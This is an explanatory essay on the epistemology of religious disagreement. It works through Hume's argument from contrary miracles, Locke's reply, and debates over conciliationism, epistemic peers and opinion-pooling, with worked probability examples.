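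| Possibility | Credence before | After A's report | After both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion A is true | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Religion B is true | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Neither is true | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

B's report lowers the credence in religion A from 0.47 to 0.33, which is still above the initial 0.10. The two reports together don't favor A or B over the other, but they are strong evidence that one of the two is true.

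That seems too generous to religion, because the table treats false reports as independent. Hume thought that the same human weaknesses produce them everywhere. Suppose that one false report is a sign that people are credulous, and makes a second eight times as probable. If neither religion is true, B's report is then to be expected after A's. The credences after both reports return to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, so the two reports together are no evidence for either religion.

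Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, compares rival religions with rival scientific theories. Physicists often have evidence that fits several theories, and they don't conclude that the evidence for each cancels out the rest. Earman adds that a sceptic could reply that scientists often come to agree as they gather more evidence, while followers of different religions might never agree on the basis of miracle reports. He thinks this argument would be more interesting than anything in Hume's essay, but that someone would still have to make it.

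### The reliability of miracle reports

Hume's argument has a second form, which doesn't require the evidence for rival miracles to be equally strong. It relies on the idea that miracle reports in general are less trustworthy if people are credulous. Believers in one religion usually reject most of the miracle stories in the others. *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* points out that this commits them to a low estimate of how reliable such stories are, namely the fraction of all miracle stories that they accept.

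Suppose there are 1,000 reports of religious miracles and a Protestant accepts 50 of them. By their own reckoning, a report picked at random has a 5% chance of being true, so they need a reason to think their 50 are different from the other 950.

They might point to a feature that makes a report more credible, such as several sincere witnesses. Suppose 80% of true reports have this feature and only 10% of false ones do. Then 40 of the 50 true reports have it, but so do 95 of the 950 false ones. A report with the feature therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being true, or about 30%. That is about six times the original 5%, but the report is still probably false.

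A second, equally strong feature would raise the probability to about 77% if it were independent of the first. Many features are not independent. For instance, a sincere witness is more likely to make sacrifices for the story, whether it is true or false.

The argument is weaker against people who accept more miracles. If a Catholic accepted 300 of the 1,000 reports, a single feature of this kind would raise the probability that a report is true from 30% to 77%. Hume was writing mainly for British Protestants who already rejected nearly all Catholic miracles, so he hardly needed to show that those reports were false. The reports that could have helped him persuade Catholics, such as those of Protestant faith healing or Joseph Smith's prophecies, mostly came after his time.

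A believer could also accept that rival miracles happened and say that demons caused them. The witnesses would then be reliable. But if only 50 of 1,000 real miracles came from God, miracles would be unreliable signs of God's approval, and the believer's own miracles would still be weak evidence for their religion.

A believer with strong enough evidence for a particular miracle can accept it despite the poor record of other reports. Similarly, a bank clerk who expects 5% of a bundle of old notes to be genuine should still accept one with a watermark that forgers can't copy. The clerk, however, can check the watermark test against notes already known to be genuine or forged.

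Millican calls Hume's claim that rival miracle stories count against one another "technically incorrect", but he still thinks that the number of incompatible religions with such stories greatly weakens the evidence for any one of them. That seems the best way to save Hume's argument, because rival stories can show how easily people come to believe false ones even if the stories don't contradict one another.

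### Which reports belong together

The 5% figure depends on which reports we count together, or what statisticians call the reference class. *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* gives an example of a bad class, which combines evidence for the Loch Ness monster with evidence that Columbus is the capital of Ohio. The poor evidence for the monster is no reason to doubt the evidence about Columbus. Hume's Protestant critics similarly wanted to count reports of biblical miracles separately from reports of Catholic ones.

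Earman agrees that the choice of class is crucial. He suspects that religious enthusiasts in general are often deceived about miracles. But he imagines a narrower group of witnesses who might rarely be deceived, because they think faith should not depend on miracles and are determined to keep false ones out of the record.

Some miracle reports might be more reliable than others, but we would need evidence that they were. An insurer can charge careful young drivers less than other young drivers because it has records of how often each group crashes. Earman concedes that there isn't enough undisputed data to compare religious miracle reports in this way. A Protestant who counts only biblical miracles can get a reliability of 100%, but only by assuming that all of those miracles happened.

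The class can also be too broad. A rumour about a weeping statue and a report from someone who risked prison to make it may both concern miracles, but we have ordinary reasons to trust the report more than the rumour. The fairest approach is to choose features that we know make testimony more reliable in other areas, such as early written statements and hostile investigators, and check every religion's reports for them.

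Earman and Millican also disagree about how strongly the testimony of several witnesses can support a miracle. Earman uses a result that the English mathematician Charles Babbage published in 1838, which shows that enough good, independent witnesses can establish any miracle, however improbable. Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in 100 million, and each witness is ten times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. Eight independent witnesses bring the odds to about even, and a ninth raises the probability to 91%.

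Millican accepts the calculation but replies that we also need reason to believe the witnesses are independent. When they belong to the same religion, it is nearly always more reasonable to suspect that they influenced one another, or that something else misled them all, than to believe that the miracle happened. This reply is strong against a report from a crowd of pilgrims but weaker when some of the witnesses are hostile to the religion, which is one reason believers value such witnesses highly.

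Earman defends a method, not any particular miracle. He says his own credences agree with Hume's claim that no testimony has ever made a religious miracle probable.

### Locke's reply

John Locke's "Discourse of Miracles" (1706) also answers an argument like Hume's. Locke held that God would give the true religion the greatest miracles. In his example, Moses turned his staff into a snake and Pharaoh's magicians did the same. Locke said that if the contest had ended there, nobody could have known which side had the truth, but Moses went on to perform wonders that the magicians could not match.

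On Rockwood's interpretation, Locke was not just saying that Moses had more evidence. He thought that the magicians' wonders did nothing at all to weaken the case for Moses. Applied to Christianity, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a good and all-powerful God revealed a religion, he would make sure that the best evidence from miracles supported it over its rivals.
2. God has revealed one of the competing religions.
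3. The best evidence from miracles supports Christianity.
4. So Christianity is the religion God revealed, and the weaker evidence for its rivals is misleading.

A game show makes the reasoning easier to see. A host hides a prize behind one of two doors and always puts more clues on the correct door. You find nine clues on the left door and three on the right. If you know the host's rule, you can be certain that the prize is behind the left door, even though the three clues on the right would normally be a reason for some doubt, as the weaker witness to the coin was.

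So Locke's reply works if its premises are true. Christians also don't have to refute every rival miracle, since they can admit that the Buddha levitated and still be just as confident in Christianity. Rockwood suggests applying the reply to religious disagreement in general.

Rockwood considers the objection that the reply is circular. If Locke decided that God would favour the greatest miracles because he already believed that Christianity had them, he assumed what he wanted to prove. Otherwise, he needs a reason for preferring this test to others. A Buddhist, for example, might say that the experience of enlightenment is better evidence than any outward miracle.

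Rockwood answers that Locke derived the test from belief in a good God, which Jews and Muslims share. Locke thought that such a God would want people to believe for good reasons and would not let a lie have better evidence than the truth. He preferred miracles to private experiences as evidence because other people can check miracles. He also accepted that if someone opposed to Jesus performed greater miracles, we should believe that person instead. So Locke was not assuming that Christianity is true.

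But the test assumes a kind of God that many of the rivals deny. Locke also ruled out any revelation that taught more than one god, however impressive its miracles, because he thought reason alone had refuted such doctrines. If he was wrong, he was letting doctrine decide which miracles count, which was Pascal's worry.

Premise 2 is an additional assumption, because God might exist without having revealed any of the competing religions. One of them would still have the best miracle stories, just as one of several losing lottery tickets has the highest number.

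Premise 3 requires comparing the evidence for different religions, which Locke barely did. He dismissed Indian stories about Brahma as obviously mythical. He ranked a miracle higher if nobody else could repeat it, and several miracles above one, but a long list of miracles is easier to invent than a short one that people can check. If a Christian is only 80% sure that they compared the evidence correctly, Locke's argument can't make them more than 80% sure of Christianity, even if the first two premises are certain. Strong evidence for a rival also gives them a reason to doubt the comparison, so rival miracles can weaken their confidence after all.

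Locke called the greater miracle "a visible and sure guide" to revelation. If it were, people who believe in a good and all-powerful God should find it fairly easy to agree on which religion has the best evidence. Christians and Muslims both believe in such a God but disagree about whether Jesus rose from the dead.

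## How to revise a belief when equally good judges disagree

Many Christians and Muslims who disagree about the resurrection have never looked into the evidence. But some have studied it for years, and the best informed on each side may be equally intelligent and honest. Conciliationism is the view that learning of such a disagreement requires you to move towards the other person's opinion or suspend judgment. Steadfastness is the view that you may sometimes keep your confidence.

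Philosophers usually test these views on restaurant bills, horse races and weather forecasts, where it is easier to say what makes two people equally good judges.

### Three definitions of an epistemic peer

An epistemic peer is someone about as well placed as you are to judge a question correctly, though philosophers define the term more precisely in different ways.

Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, counts people as peers, or equally good judges, if they are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning powers and background information. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, puts more stress on evidence. On his definition, two peers have seen the same evidence and arguments, and neither has any particular reason to think themselves better at assessing them. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says you count a friend as a peer if you think the two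 of you would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement.

Someone can be a peer in one sense and not in another. Two weather forecasters may have the same training and data, but if one of them is drunk, they are not equally likely to be right. Two pollsters who question different samples of the same size may be equally likely to be right without sharing any evidence. Elga's definition bears most directly on what to believe, but it is the hardest to apply when nobody can check the answers. Philosophers disagree about whether religious opponents ever meet it. This section assumes for now that some do.

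### The restaurant bill

The best-known case comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five of you finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but your friend does the same and gets $45. The two of you have often done this before, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

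To see why, suppose each of you gets such sums right 90% of the time, and you make mistakes independently and never make the same one. You will be right and she will be wrong 9% of the time, she will be right and you wrong another 9%, and you will both be wrong 1%. So when your answers differ, yours is right about 47% of the time, and your credence in $43 should fall from 0.9 to about 0.47. Even if she were less reliable than you, and right only 80% of the time, your credence should still fall to about 0.64.

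Christensen argues that, before either of you did the sum, you would have said that if your answers differed, each of you was equally likely to have made the mistake. Now that you disagree, your reasoning seems convincing to you, but you knew in advance that it would. He compares the case to two watches of the same make, with equally good records, that show 4:10 and 4:20. Wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

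On this view, you should become less confident even if you got the sum right. If 17 diners who were brilliant at arithmetic all said $45, a merely competent diner would be irrational to ignore them, even if the answer was $43. Christensen also imagines a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that somebody had given them a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate. The doctor should have the dose checked, even if they are among the 1% who calculate correctly.

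### Feldman's case for suspending judgment

Feldman taught a course on religion to students who held many different views and politely agreed that reasonable people can disagree. He came to think that this attitude makes little sense once people have shared their evidence. In his main example, a detective has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and knows that only one of them is guilty. Evidence against either suspect is evidence that the other is innocent, so she should suspend judgment.

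Feldman takes the case to support the Uniqueness Thesis, which says that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude towards a claim: belief, disbelief or suspended judgment. Applied to God, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theist and an atheist are peers who have shared their evidence as fully as they can.
2. That evidence justifies only one attitude towards God's existence.
3. So at least one of them has misjudged it.
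4. Neither has a good reason to think that the other is the one who did.
5. So both should suspend judgment.

A believer might answer that some evidence can't be shared, such as a sense of God's presence, or just a strong feeling that the arguments favour God. Feldman compares this to two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing on the lawn, and the other sees nobody there. Neither can have the other's experience, but Feldman argues that "evidence of evidence is evidence", so each person's report gives the other some evidence. Once they have told each other what they see, neither can reasonably assume that the other's eyes are at fault.

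Benton's *Religious Diversity and Disagreement* gives a counterexample to that slogan. You put an apple in a box. Joe knows only that the box contains an apple, a ball or some cheese. You tell him it isn't a ball, which gives him some evidence that it is cheese. You know he has this evidence, but it gives you no reason to think the box contains cheese, because you know you put an apple there. This counterexample helps a believer only if the believer already knows the answer, and a peer's disagreement calls that knowledge into question.

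Feldman does not think people should suspend judgment in every dispute. He thinks defenders of astrology are misjudging the evidence, and he leaves open whether some religious disputes are like that. But he admits that his argument challenges his own atheism. He says he would need to explain away religious belief to defend his atheism, for instance by treating belief as the product of a psychological need, and he has no confidence in his ability to judge such explanations.

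Suspending judgment is also too crude a response for some disagreements. Kelly points out that an atheist and an agnostic can't meet halfway between disbelief and suspended judgment. And if two theists and one atheist all suspend judgment, the atheist's opinion has counted as much as the two theists' opinions combined. Credences avoid the difficulty, because an agnostic with a credence of 0.5 in God's existence and an atheist with one of 0.1 can meet at 0.3.

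### Giving a peer equal weight

Elga argues that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own, a position called the equal weight view. Suppose you and a friend you consider an equally good judge disagree about the winners of 100 horse races. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict each time, you should expect to have been right about 70 times. You would then have strong evidence that you are the better judge without having checked any results. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should not have favoured your own verdicts.

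Elga's view does not always require you to move halfway towards the other person's answer. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and it is hot, you can favour your own. His exact rule is that your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have had before thinking the question through, given that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen states the idea behind the words "before thinking the question through" as a principle he calls Independence: when you assess how far to trust someone's opinion on a disputed claim, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion of it. Otherwise you could argue that the share is $43, that your friend said $45, and that she has therefore made a mistake, and you could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way.

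Under Independence, you can still dismiss some opinions. If your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can keep your answer. Christensen explains that you have made a common-sense check that hardly ever fails, and she evidently hasn't. You can also keep your answer if you have done the sum several times, on paper and with a calculator, and your friend says that she has too but still gets $45. Honest mistakes are so unlikely after all that checking that something odd must have happened. You know that you aren't joking or lying, but you can't be as sure about her. You could have reasoned like this before seeing the bill, so you are not relying on the disputed sum.

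The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a religious example that is harder to judge. Someone converts to a religion that teaches that wealth biases people about spiritual matters. When a wealthy friend rejects the religion, the convert discounts the friend's opinion because of this teaching. This violates Independence, because the convert's reason for distrusting the friend comes from the disputed religion. Yet it seems less dogmatic than the reply about the bill, since the convert had that reason before knowing what the friend thought. However, any religion, true or false, could teach that its critics are biased, and its followers could then dismiss those critics.

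A radical sceptic causes a different problem for Independence. Someone who doubts that human reasoning is reliable has called into question everything you could use to show that you are the better judge. If you had to treat everyone you couldn't independently fault as a peer, you would have to take that doubt very seriously. Christensen answers that a disagreement should move you a long way only if you have strong independent grounds for trusting the other person, as you do with the friend in the restaurant, and not just because you have no reason to distrust them. People who disagree with you about religion rarely have a record of checked answers like the friend's.

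### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly thinks the equal weight view leaves out too much of the evidence. Suppose you and I have the same evidence, and it supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You judge it correctly and arrive at 0.2, but I misjudge it badly and arrive at 0.8. Under the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that we should move equally far when only one of us made a mistake.

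In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They then split the difference at 0.8. Kelly argues that the equal weight view makes 0.8 the reasonable credence for both, although each has learned only that the other made a similar mistake. If he is right, the view implies that two credulous believers could make a baseless belief reasonable by telling each other about it.

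Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, in which both the original evidence and the peers' opinions affect what you should believe. He once held that a person who had judged the evidence correctly could ignore a peer who hadn't. He now rejects that because of cases like the earlier one, in which experts mistakenly think they have found a flaw in a correct proof.

Christensen agrees with Kelly that the two careless peers are not reasonable. He thinks compromise is the right response to the disagreement, but the disagreement is only one piece of evidence, and responding to it correctly can't repair people's earlier mistakes. He still thinks the person who arrived at 0.2 should move to 0.5. A bystander who saw the evidence and both opinions could settle on a lower figure, because the two opinions would roughly balance, leaving the original evidence to decide. The person who arrived at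 0.2 can't do the same, because nobody can use their own opinion to check their own reasoning.

In Christensen's example of a drug trial, you know that you may have taken a pill that impairs your ability to do algebra. This gives you a reason to doubt your answer to an algebra problem, but it doesn't give someone else working on the same problem a reason to doubt theirs, even though they know the same facts about you.

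Kelly has a good point about what the evidence supports, but his view gives people little help during a dispute, because a Christian and a Muslim who disagree about the resurrection will each think they judged the evidence correctly.

### Reasons for staying steadfast

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen noticed that he disagreed on many questions with people at least as well informed and capable as himself. Christensen quotes his suggestion that he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. Christensen replies that if his only evidence of this insight is the disagreement itself, his claim to have it is no better founded than a forecaster's claim to have outdone an equally good colleague. Van Inwagen's opponents could claim such an insight too.

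A moral example makes steadfastness more attractive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone in colonial America who is strongly inclined to think slavery abhorrent, although the majority accept it. If this person needed independent grounds for thinking themselves the better judge, they might have to give up a true and important belief. But some independent grounds did exist, since many defenders of slavery profited from it and the majority had rarely consulted the people they enslaved. The example is a good argument against deferring to the majority, but a weaker one against deferring to peers.

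Other philosophers defend steadfastness by rejecting the Uniqueness Thesis in favour of permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one reasonable response. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one. If each recognises that the other's credence is perfectly reasonable, it is hard to see why either should change their own.

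Christensen replies with a higher-stakes case. Two doctors study the same patient. One has a credence of 0.65 in diagnosis A and 0.35 in diagnosis B, and the other has the reverse, because the first cares more about simplicity and the second about fit with the data. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion equally well.

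Permissivism faces two further problems in religion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if people on all sides reason well, their disagreement may be a sign that good reasoning on religious questions does not reliably lead to the truth. Religious disagreements are also extreme. The evidence might permit credences of both 0.7 and 0.65, but it is less plausible that it permits both near certainty that Jesus rose from the dead and near certainty that he did not.

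A permissivist could reply that believers and unbelievers not only weigh evidence differently but also start from different fundamental principles. Feldman answers that once people discover that their starting points differ, they need reasons for preferring their own. Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, objects that this treats religious disputes too much like ordinary ones, in which people share most of their background assumptions. If a theist and an atheist disagree about what counts as a good reason, they may have no neutral way to compare their principles. That would explain why they can't settle the dispute, but it would not make either more likely to be right.

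### Five peers from five religions

Suppose that five peers belong to five religions that contradict one another. Each has a credence of 0.9 in their own religion and 0.025 in each of the other four. These add up to 1, so each is certain that one of the five religions is true. If they all adopt the average, their credence in each religion becomes

(0.9 + 4 × 0.025) ÷ 5 = 0.2

Each of the five should now think their own religion is probably false. But they are all still certain that one of the five religions is true, because none of them doubted it to begin with. Averaging lowers their confidence only in the claims they disagree about.

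The table shows what happens if unbelieving peers join them. Each unbeliever has a credence of 0.9 that none of the five religions is true, and 0.02 in each one.

| Unbelieving peers who join the five believers | Credence in each religion | Credence that one of the five is true | Credence that none is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
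| 10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A single unbeliever is enough to end the group's certainty. With five, unbelievers make up only half the group, but the credence that none of the religions is true is about four times the credence in any one religion. This is because the unbelievers all support the same possibility, while the believers divide their support among five. A claim that several of the religions share, such as that there is a High God, would keep more support than any single religion.

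The averages also depend on who is in the group. If four more peers from the first religion joined the original five, the credence in that religion would rise from 0.2 to 0.51. But if those four had copied their belief from the first member, they should not count as four more judges.

### Other ways to combine opinions

Averaging is one of several pooling rules, which are ways to combine people's credences into one. Another is geometric pooling, which multiplies everyone's credences in each possibility and takes a root of the product (the tenth root for ten people). It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

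For the five believers alone, both rules give each religion 0.2. But when five unbelievers join them, averaging gives a credence of 0.45 that none of the religions is true, while geometric pooling gives 0, because it multiplies the credences together and the believers gave that possibility 0. If each believer had given that possibility 0.01, and 0.89 to their own religion, geometric pooling would have given it 0.37.

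When peers average their credences, the result can depend on whether they do so before or after learning new evidence. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in some claim. If they average them to get 0.5, then learn a fact with a likelihood ratio of 9, their credence rises to 0.9. If they learn the fact first, their credences rise to 0.99 and 0.5, and the average is only 0.74. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) criticises Elga's framework because the order can matter in this way. Geometric pooling gives 0.9 in either order, but it lets one person's certainty overrule everybody else, which seems a serious fault.

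Averaging also gives the wrong result when peers nearly agree. Christensen imagines having a credence of 0.92 in a claim, after allowing for the chance of a mistake, and then learning that a peer who judged it in much the same way has a credence of 0.91. Averaging would slightly lower his credence, but it should rise, because the peer's opinion makes it less likely that he made a mistake. Elga also says that equal weight does not, in general, mean averaging. So the figure of 0.2 for each of the five religions is a rough illustration of how far disagreement might lower someone's confidence.

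### Aumann's agreement theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that may seem to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. It says that two people must have the same credence in a claim if three conditions hold:

- They had the same credences before they received any evidence.
- They have both updated those credences correctly, by Bayes' rule.
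- Their present credences in the claim are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Surprisingly, the judges need not tell each other their evidence. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob want to know whether the card is either the 1 or the 4. It is the 1. Alice learns only that the card is a 1 or a 2, so her credence is one half. Bob learns only that it is not the 4, so his is one third. Each knows what kind of information the other received, but not what it was.

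They announce their credences. Bob learns nothing from Alice's, because she would also have said one half if she had learned that the card was the 3 or the 4. Alice learns from Bob's that the card is not the 4, which she already knew, so she says one half again. Bob can then work out that the card is not the 3, because if it were, Alice's credence would have dropped to zero. He changes his credence to one half, and they agree.

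Most religious disagreements meet none of the three conditions. Believers and unbelievers start with very different credences. Nobody updates perfectly, and each side often suspects the other of bias. People's credences in the Trinity, for example, aren't common knowledge, since few people have put a number on theirs. When a disagreement lasts, the theorem implies that at least one condition has failed, but it doesn't show which one or who is mistaken.

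### Lewis's defence of epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, defended a more demanding policy in the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Lewis argues that in most cases you should give hardly any weight to which view you find most persuasive, and should instead stay close to what an idealised group of experts would agree on. Lewis compares people's minds to instruments measuring the same thing, and argues that yours deserves no special weight just because it is yours.

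If everybody repeated the consensus, it would soon stop being good evidence, because nobody would be judging independently. Lewis avoids this by distinguishing how things seem to you from what you believe after taking everyone else's judgment into account. You can report and argue for your impression while relying on your considered belief to decide what to do.

For religion, the policy implies that hardly anyone should be confident of a distinctive doctrine, because no broad group of experts across the religions agrees on one. Confident atheists would also have to reconsider, but how far depends on whom they count as experts. Going by the PhilPapers survey, someone would probably be an atheist if they deferred to philosophers in general, but would probably believe in God if they deferred to philosophers of religion. So a modest person still has to decide who the best judges are, which believers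 and atheists also disagree about.

### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Benton describes a common objection to conciliationism, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Conciliationism says that you should lose confidence in a claim if many of your peers reject it.
2. Many philosophers who are the peers of conciliationists reject conciliationism.
3. So, by their own rule, conciliationists should lose confidence in conciliationism.

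Elga answered in a later paper, *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), that the rule should apply to every dispute except disputes about the rule itself. He argued that any basic policy for forming beliefs needs such an exemption, because it can't coherently recommend both itself and a conflicting policy. He compared such a policy to a consumer magazine that reviews other consumer magazines. The magazine can't tell readers to follow both its own advice about toasters and a rival's conflicting advice. But a religious believer might ask for a similar exemption for a basic religious commitment.

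A better reply is to accept the conclusion. The argument shows only that supporters of conciliationism should be less sure of it, not that it is false, and a claim can be true even if nobody can justifiably be confident of it. Christensen wrote in 2007 that if half of the peers who read the paper carefully remained unconvinced, it would be irrational for him to stay as confident as he was. He later told the website 3:16 AM that the disagreement had significantly reduced his confidence in conciliationism, though probably by less than the view requires.

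Someone who is unsure about conciliationism still has a reason to move somewhat toward a peer's view. Suppose your credence in your religion is 0.9, a peer's is 0.1, and you think the equal weight view and steadfastness are equally likely to be correct. If the equal weight view is correct, you should move to 0.5, and if steadfastness is correct, you may stay at 0.9. A compromise would be 0.7. A firm defender of steadfastness may reject that compromise too. But to justify not moving, they would have to be almost certain that conciliationism is wrong, which is a strong claim when able philosophers are so divided about it.

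## Who counts as an equal judge of claims that are hard to test

Conciliationists think you should move towards a peer's opinion, but you can't apply this until you know who your peers are. Two friends splitting a restaurant bill can know they are equally good at it because they have often disagreed before and then found out who was right. A Christian and a Muslim who disagree about God have no such record, and they may not even agree on how to tell who is right.

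### Questions with and without a check

Philosophers usually illustrate disagreement with disputes that can be checked, unlike most religious disputes. Feldman and Warfield's *Introduction* gives the example of two expert weather forecasters, who can wait and see what the weather does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sibling who disagrees with you about which room the family piano stood in, and then turns to the disagreement about whether Jesus rose from the dead. An old photograph could settle the dispute about the piano, but not the one about the resurrection.

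| Question | A check that both sides accept | Record of past answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is each person's share of the bill? | A calculator | Many earlier dinners |
| Will it rain tomorrow? | Tomorrow's weather | Years of forecasts |
| Which room was the piano in? | An old photograph | Other childhood memories |
| Do people live again on earth after they die? | None | None |

Some religious claims can be tested. Thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Jesus to return on 22 October 1844, and he didn't. But most central doctrines don't give a date on which they could be checked. People who believe in an afterlife sometimes cite near-death experiences or children's apparent memories of earlier lives, but unbelievers explain these in other ways. The dead may discover that there is an afterlife if one exists, but nobody will ever be able to confirm that there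 isn't one.

Without a track record, you don't know how good your opponent's judgment is, or your own. Suppose you answer a yes-or-no question about the afterlife. You think there is a 50% chance that people get such questions right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that they do no better than a coin toss. You should then be 70% confident in your answer.

Now someone who has thought about the question separately gives the opposite answer. Two good judges would disagree 18% of the time and two people guessing at random 50% of the time, so your credence that people are good at such questions should fall from 0.5 to about 0.26. Your confidence in your own answer should fall to 50%. If ten people, including you, split evenly, your credence that people are good at such questions should fall below 0.01.

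A believer can object that people are not all equally good at judging religious questions. Perhaps some see the truth clearly and others don't see it at all, in which case we should expect an even split. The believer then needs a reason to think they are among those who see clearly.

### Disputes that are tangled together

One objection to Elga's equal weight view is that it would make people suspend judgment on almost every controversial question. Elga answered with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, including whether human beings have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. She doesn't count Beth as a peer, so Elga's view doesn't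 require her to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

In religious disputes, the two sides often also disagree about the related questions they could use to compare their records. A theist and an atheist, for example, will probably disagree about whether suffering could serve some good purpose.

Elga is right that Ann has no record showing Beth to be her equal, but this does not show that Ann is the better judge. Ann's only reason for thinking Beth was wrong about souls is that they disagree. Elga himself argued, in his example of 100 horse races, that you can't learn that you are a better judge than your friend by comparing your verdicts with theirs. Ann could reply that you start the races with good reason to think your friend is as reliable as you are, while she has no such reason in Beth's case. But she also has no independent reason to think Beth is less reliable, and Beth can dismiss Ann's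 opinion in the same way.

Because these claims are connected, Beth's supposed mistakes also look more numerous than they are. Someone who doesn't believe in souls will probably also reject ghosts, rebirth and prayers to dead saints, so an opponent who treats these as four separate mistakes is overcounting.

Ann could avoid the problem by defining a peer more strictly, as someone with identical evidence. Hardly anybody would then have a peer, because no two people have read exactly the same books or had the same experiences. Dormandy (2023), in *Religious Disagreement*, objects that this misses why disagreement is worrying, since the other person may have noticed something you haven't. Lougheed (2021), in *Are There Empirically Informed Solutions to the Problem of Religious Disagreement?*, thinks that if you aren't sure whether somebody is your peer, you have reason to act as if they are.

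In tangled disputes, people lack both the evidence that would require them to meet halfway and the evidence that would justify staying confident. Anyone who wants to stay confident needs some other ground for thinking that they are better placed to judge than their opponent. A useful test of any such ground is whether a follower of a rival religion, or an atheist, could appeal to it with equal right. If so, it doesn't favour either side.

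### Private insight

Peter van Inwagen once claimed to have an "incommunicable insight" in his disagreement with David Lewis, one of the most admired American philosophers of his time. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen explains that Lewis rejected several of his views, including the view that we can't have free will if earlier events determine everything we do. Lewis already understood every argument that van Inwagen could give him.

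Van Inwagen called the insight only his "best guess". He was sure only that some good answer must exist, because otherwise nobody could justifiably hold a philosophical opinion that equally able people reject.

The appeal to insight fails the test because Lewis could have claimed an insight too. Van Inwagen later changed his mind, and De Cruz quotes his 2010 conclusion that he and Lewis had both been rational.

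But van Inwagen had another argument, which does not depend on insight. He pointed out that well-informed and intelligent people also disagree about politics, such as whether capital punishment deters murder, and that hardly anyone gives up their political opinions as a result. He suspected critics of religion of a double standard. His main example was the Victorian writer W. K. Clifford, who argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen says everybody knows that religion is the target of Clifford's lecture, though the lecture hardly mentions it.

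The charge is fair against someone who tells believers to suspend judgment but is certain about capital punishment. That critic could be consistent by being less certain about both. But political claims can also be partly checked. Researchers can compare murder rates before and after a state abolishes the death penalty, even if they disagree about what the figures show, while nobody can make a similar comparison for rebirth. A critic can therefore hold both kinds of belief to the same standard and still conclude that the political ones meet it better.

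### Religious experience

A believer might say that their insight comes from experience. William Alston compared religious experience with the senses, but nearly everyone has working senses and can't help relying on them, while many people never have a religious experience. Schellenberg argues that a way of forming beliefs needs independent support before we trust it, unless it is nearly universal and unavoidable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston replied that there is no reason to think every trustworthy way of forming beliefs is common to all adults.

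Alston is right that a rare ability can be reliable. A few people have perfect pitch and can name a note as soon as they hear it. But anyone with a piano can check their answers, and people with perfect pitch agree with one another, while people who have religious experiences often disagree.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a Muslim who has felt God's presence and a Buddhist whose experiences in meditation seem to show that there is no lasting self. Neither can have the other's experience, but each one's report gives the other some evidence, as with Feldman's two people at the window. If each found their own experience equally convincing, it is hard to see why either should give theirs more weight.

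A possible reply is that people use the same words for very different experiences. Two people may both call their experiences "utterly profound" even though one was much more powerful than the other. Someone who has had an overwhelming experience can easily imagine that other people's were weaker, but can hardly imagine a stronger one. The encyclopedia suggests that this person might reasonably conclude that their own experience is better evidence.

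But two hospital patients who both rate their pain at ten out of ten could reason the same way. Each can easily imagine that the other is exaggerating, and neither can imagine anything worse than their own pain. They can't each be in more pain than the other. The intensity of a religious experience also doesn't show what caused it.

Atheists can also appeal to experience. Some have prayed in a time of terrible suffering and felt no response. Arguing from an absence may be harder, since God might be there without being felt, but their experience is still some evidence against a God who comforts everyone who asks.

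*Islamic Insights on Religious Disagreement* (Turner, 2024) quotes the Muslim theologian Abu Mansur al-Maturidi (d. 944), who observed that all sects think themselves right and the others wrong. He concluded that following one's own community could not be a sound basis for belief. He also rejected private inspiration as a basis, and held that a believer needs an argument that can persuade fair-minded people. Turner points out that this requirement doesn't resolve the problem, because a Muslim and a Christian may both have arguments for their beliefs, know each other's arguments, and still disagree.

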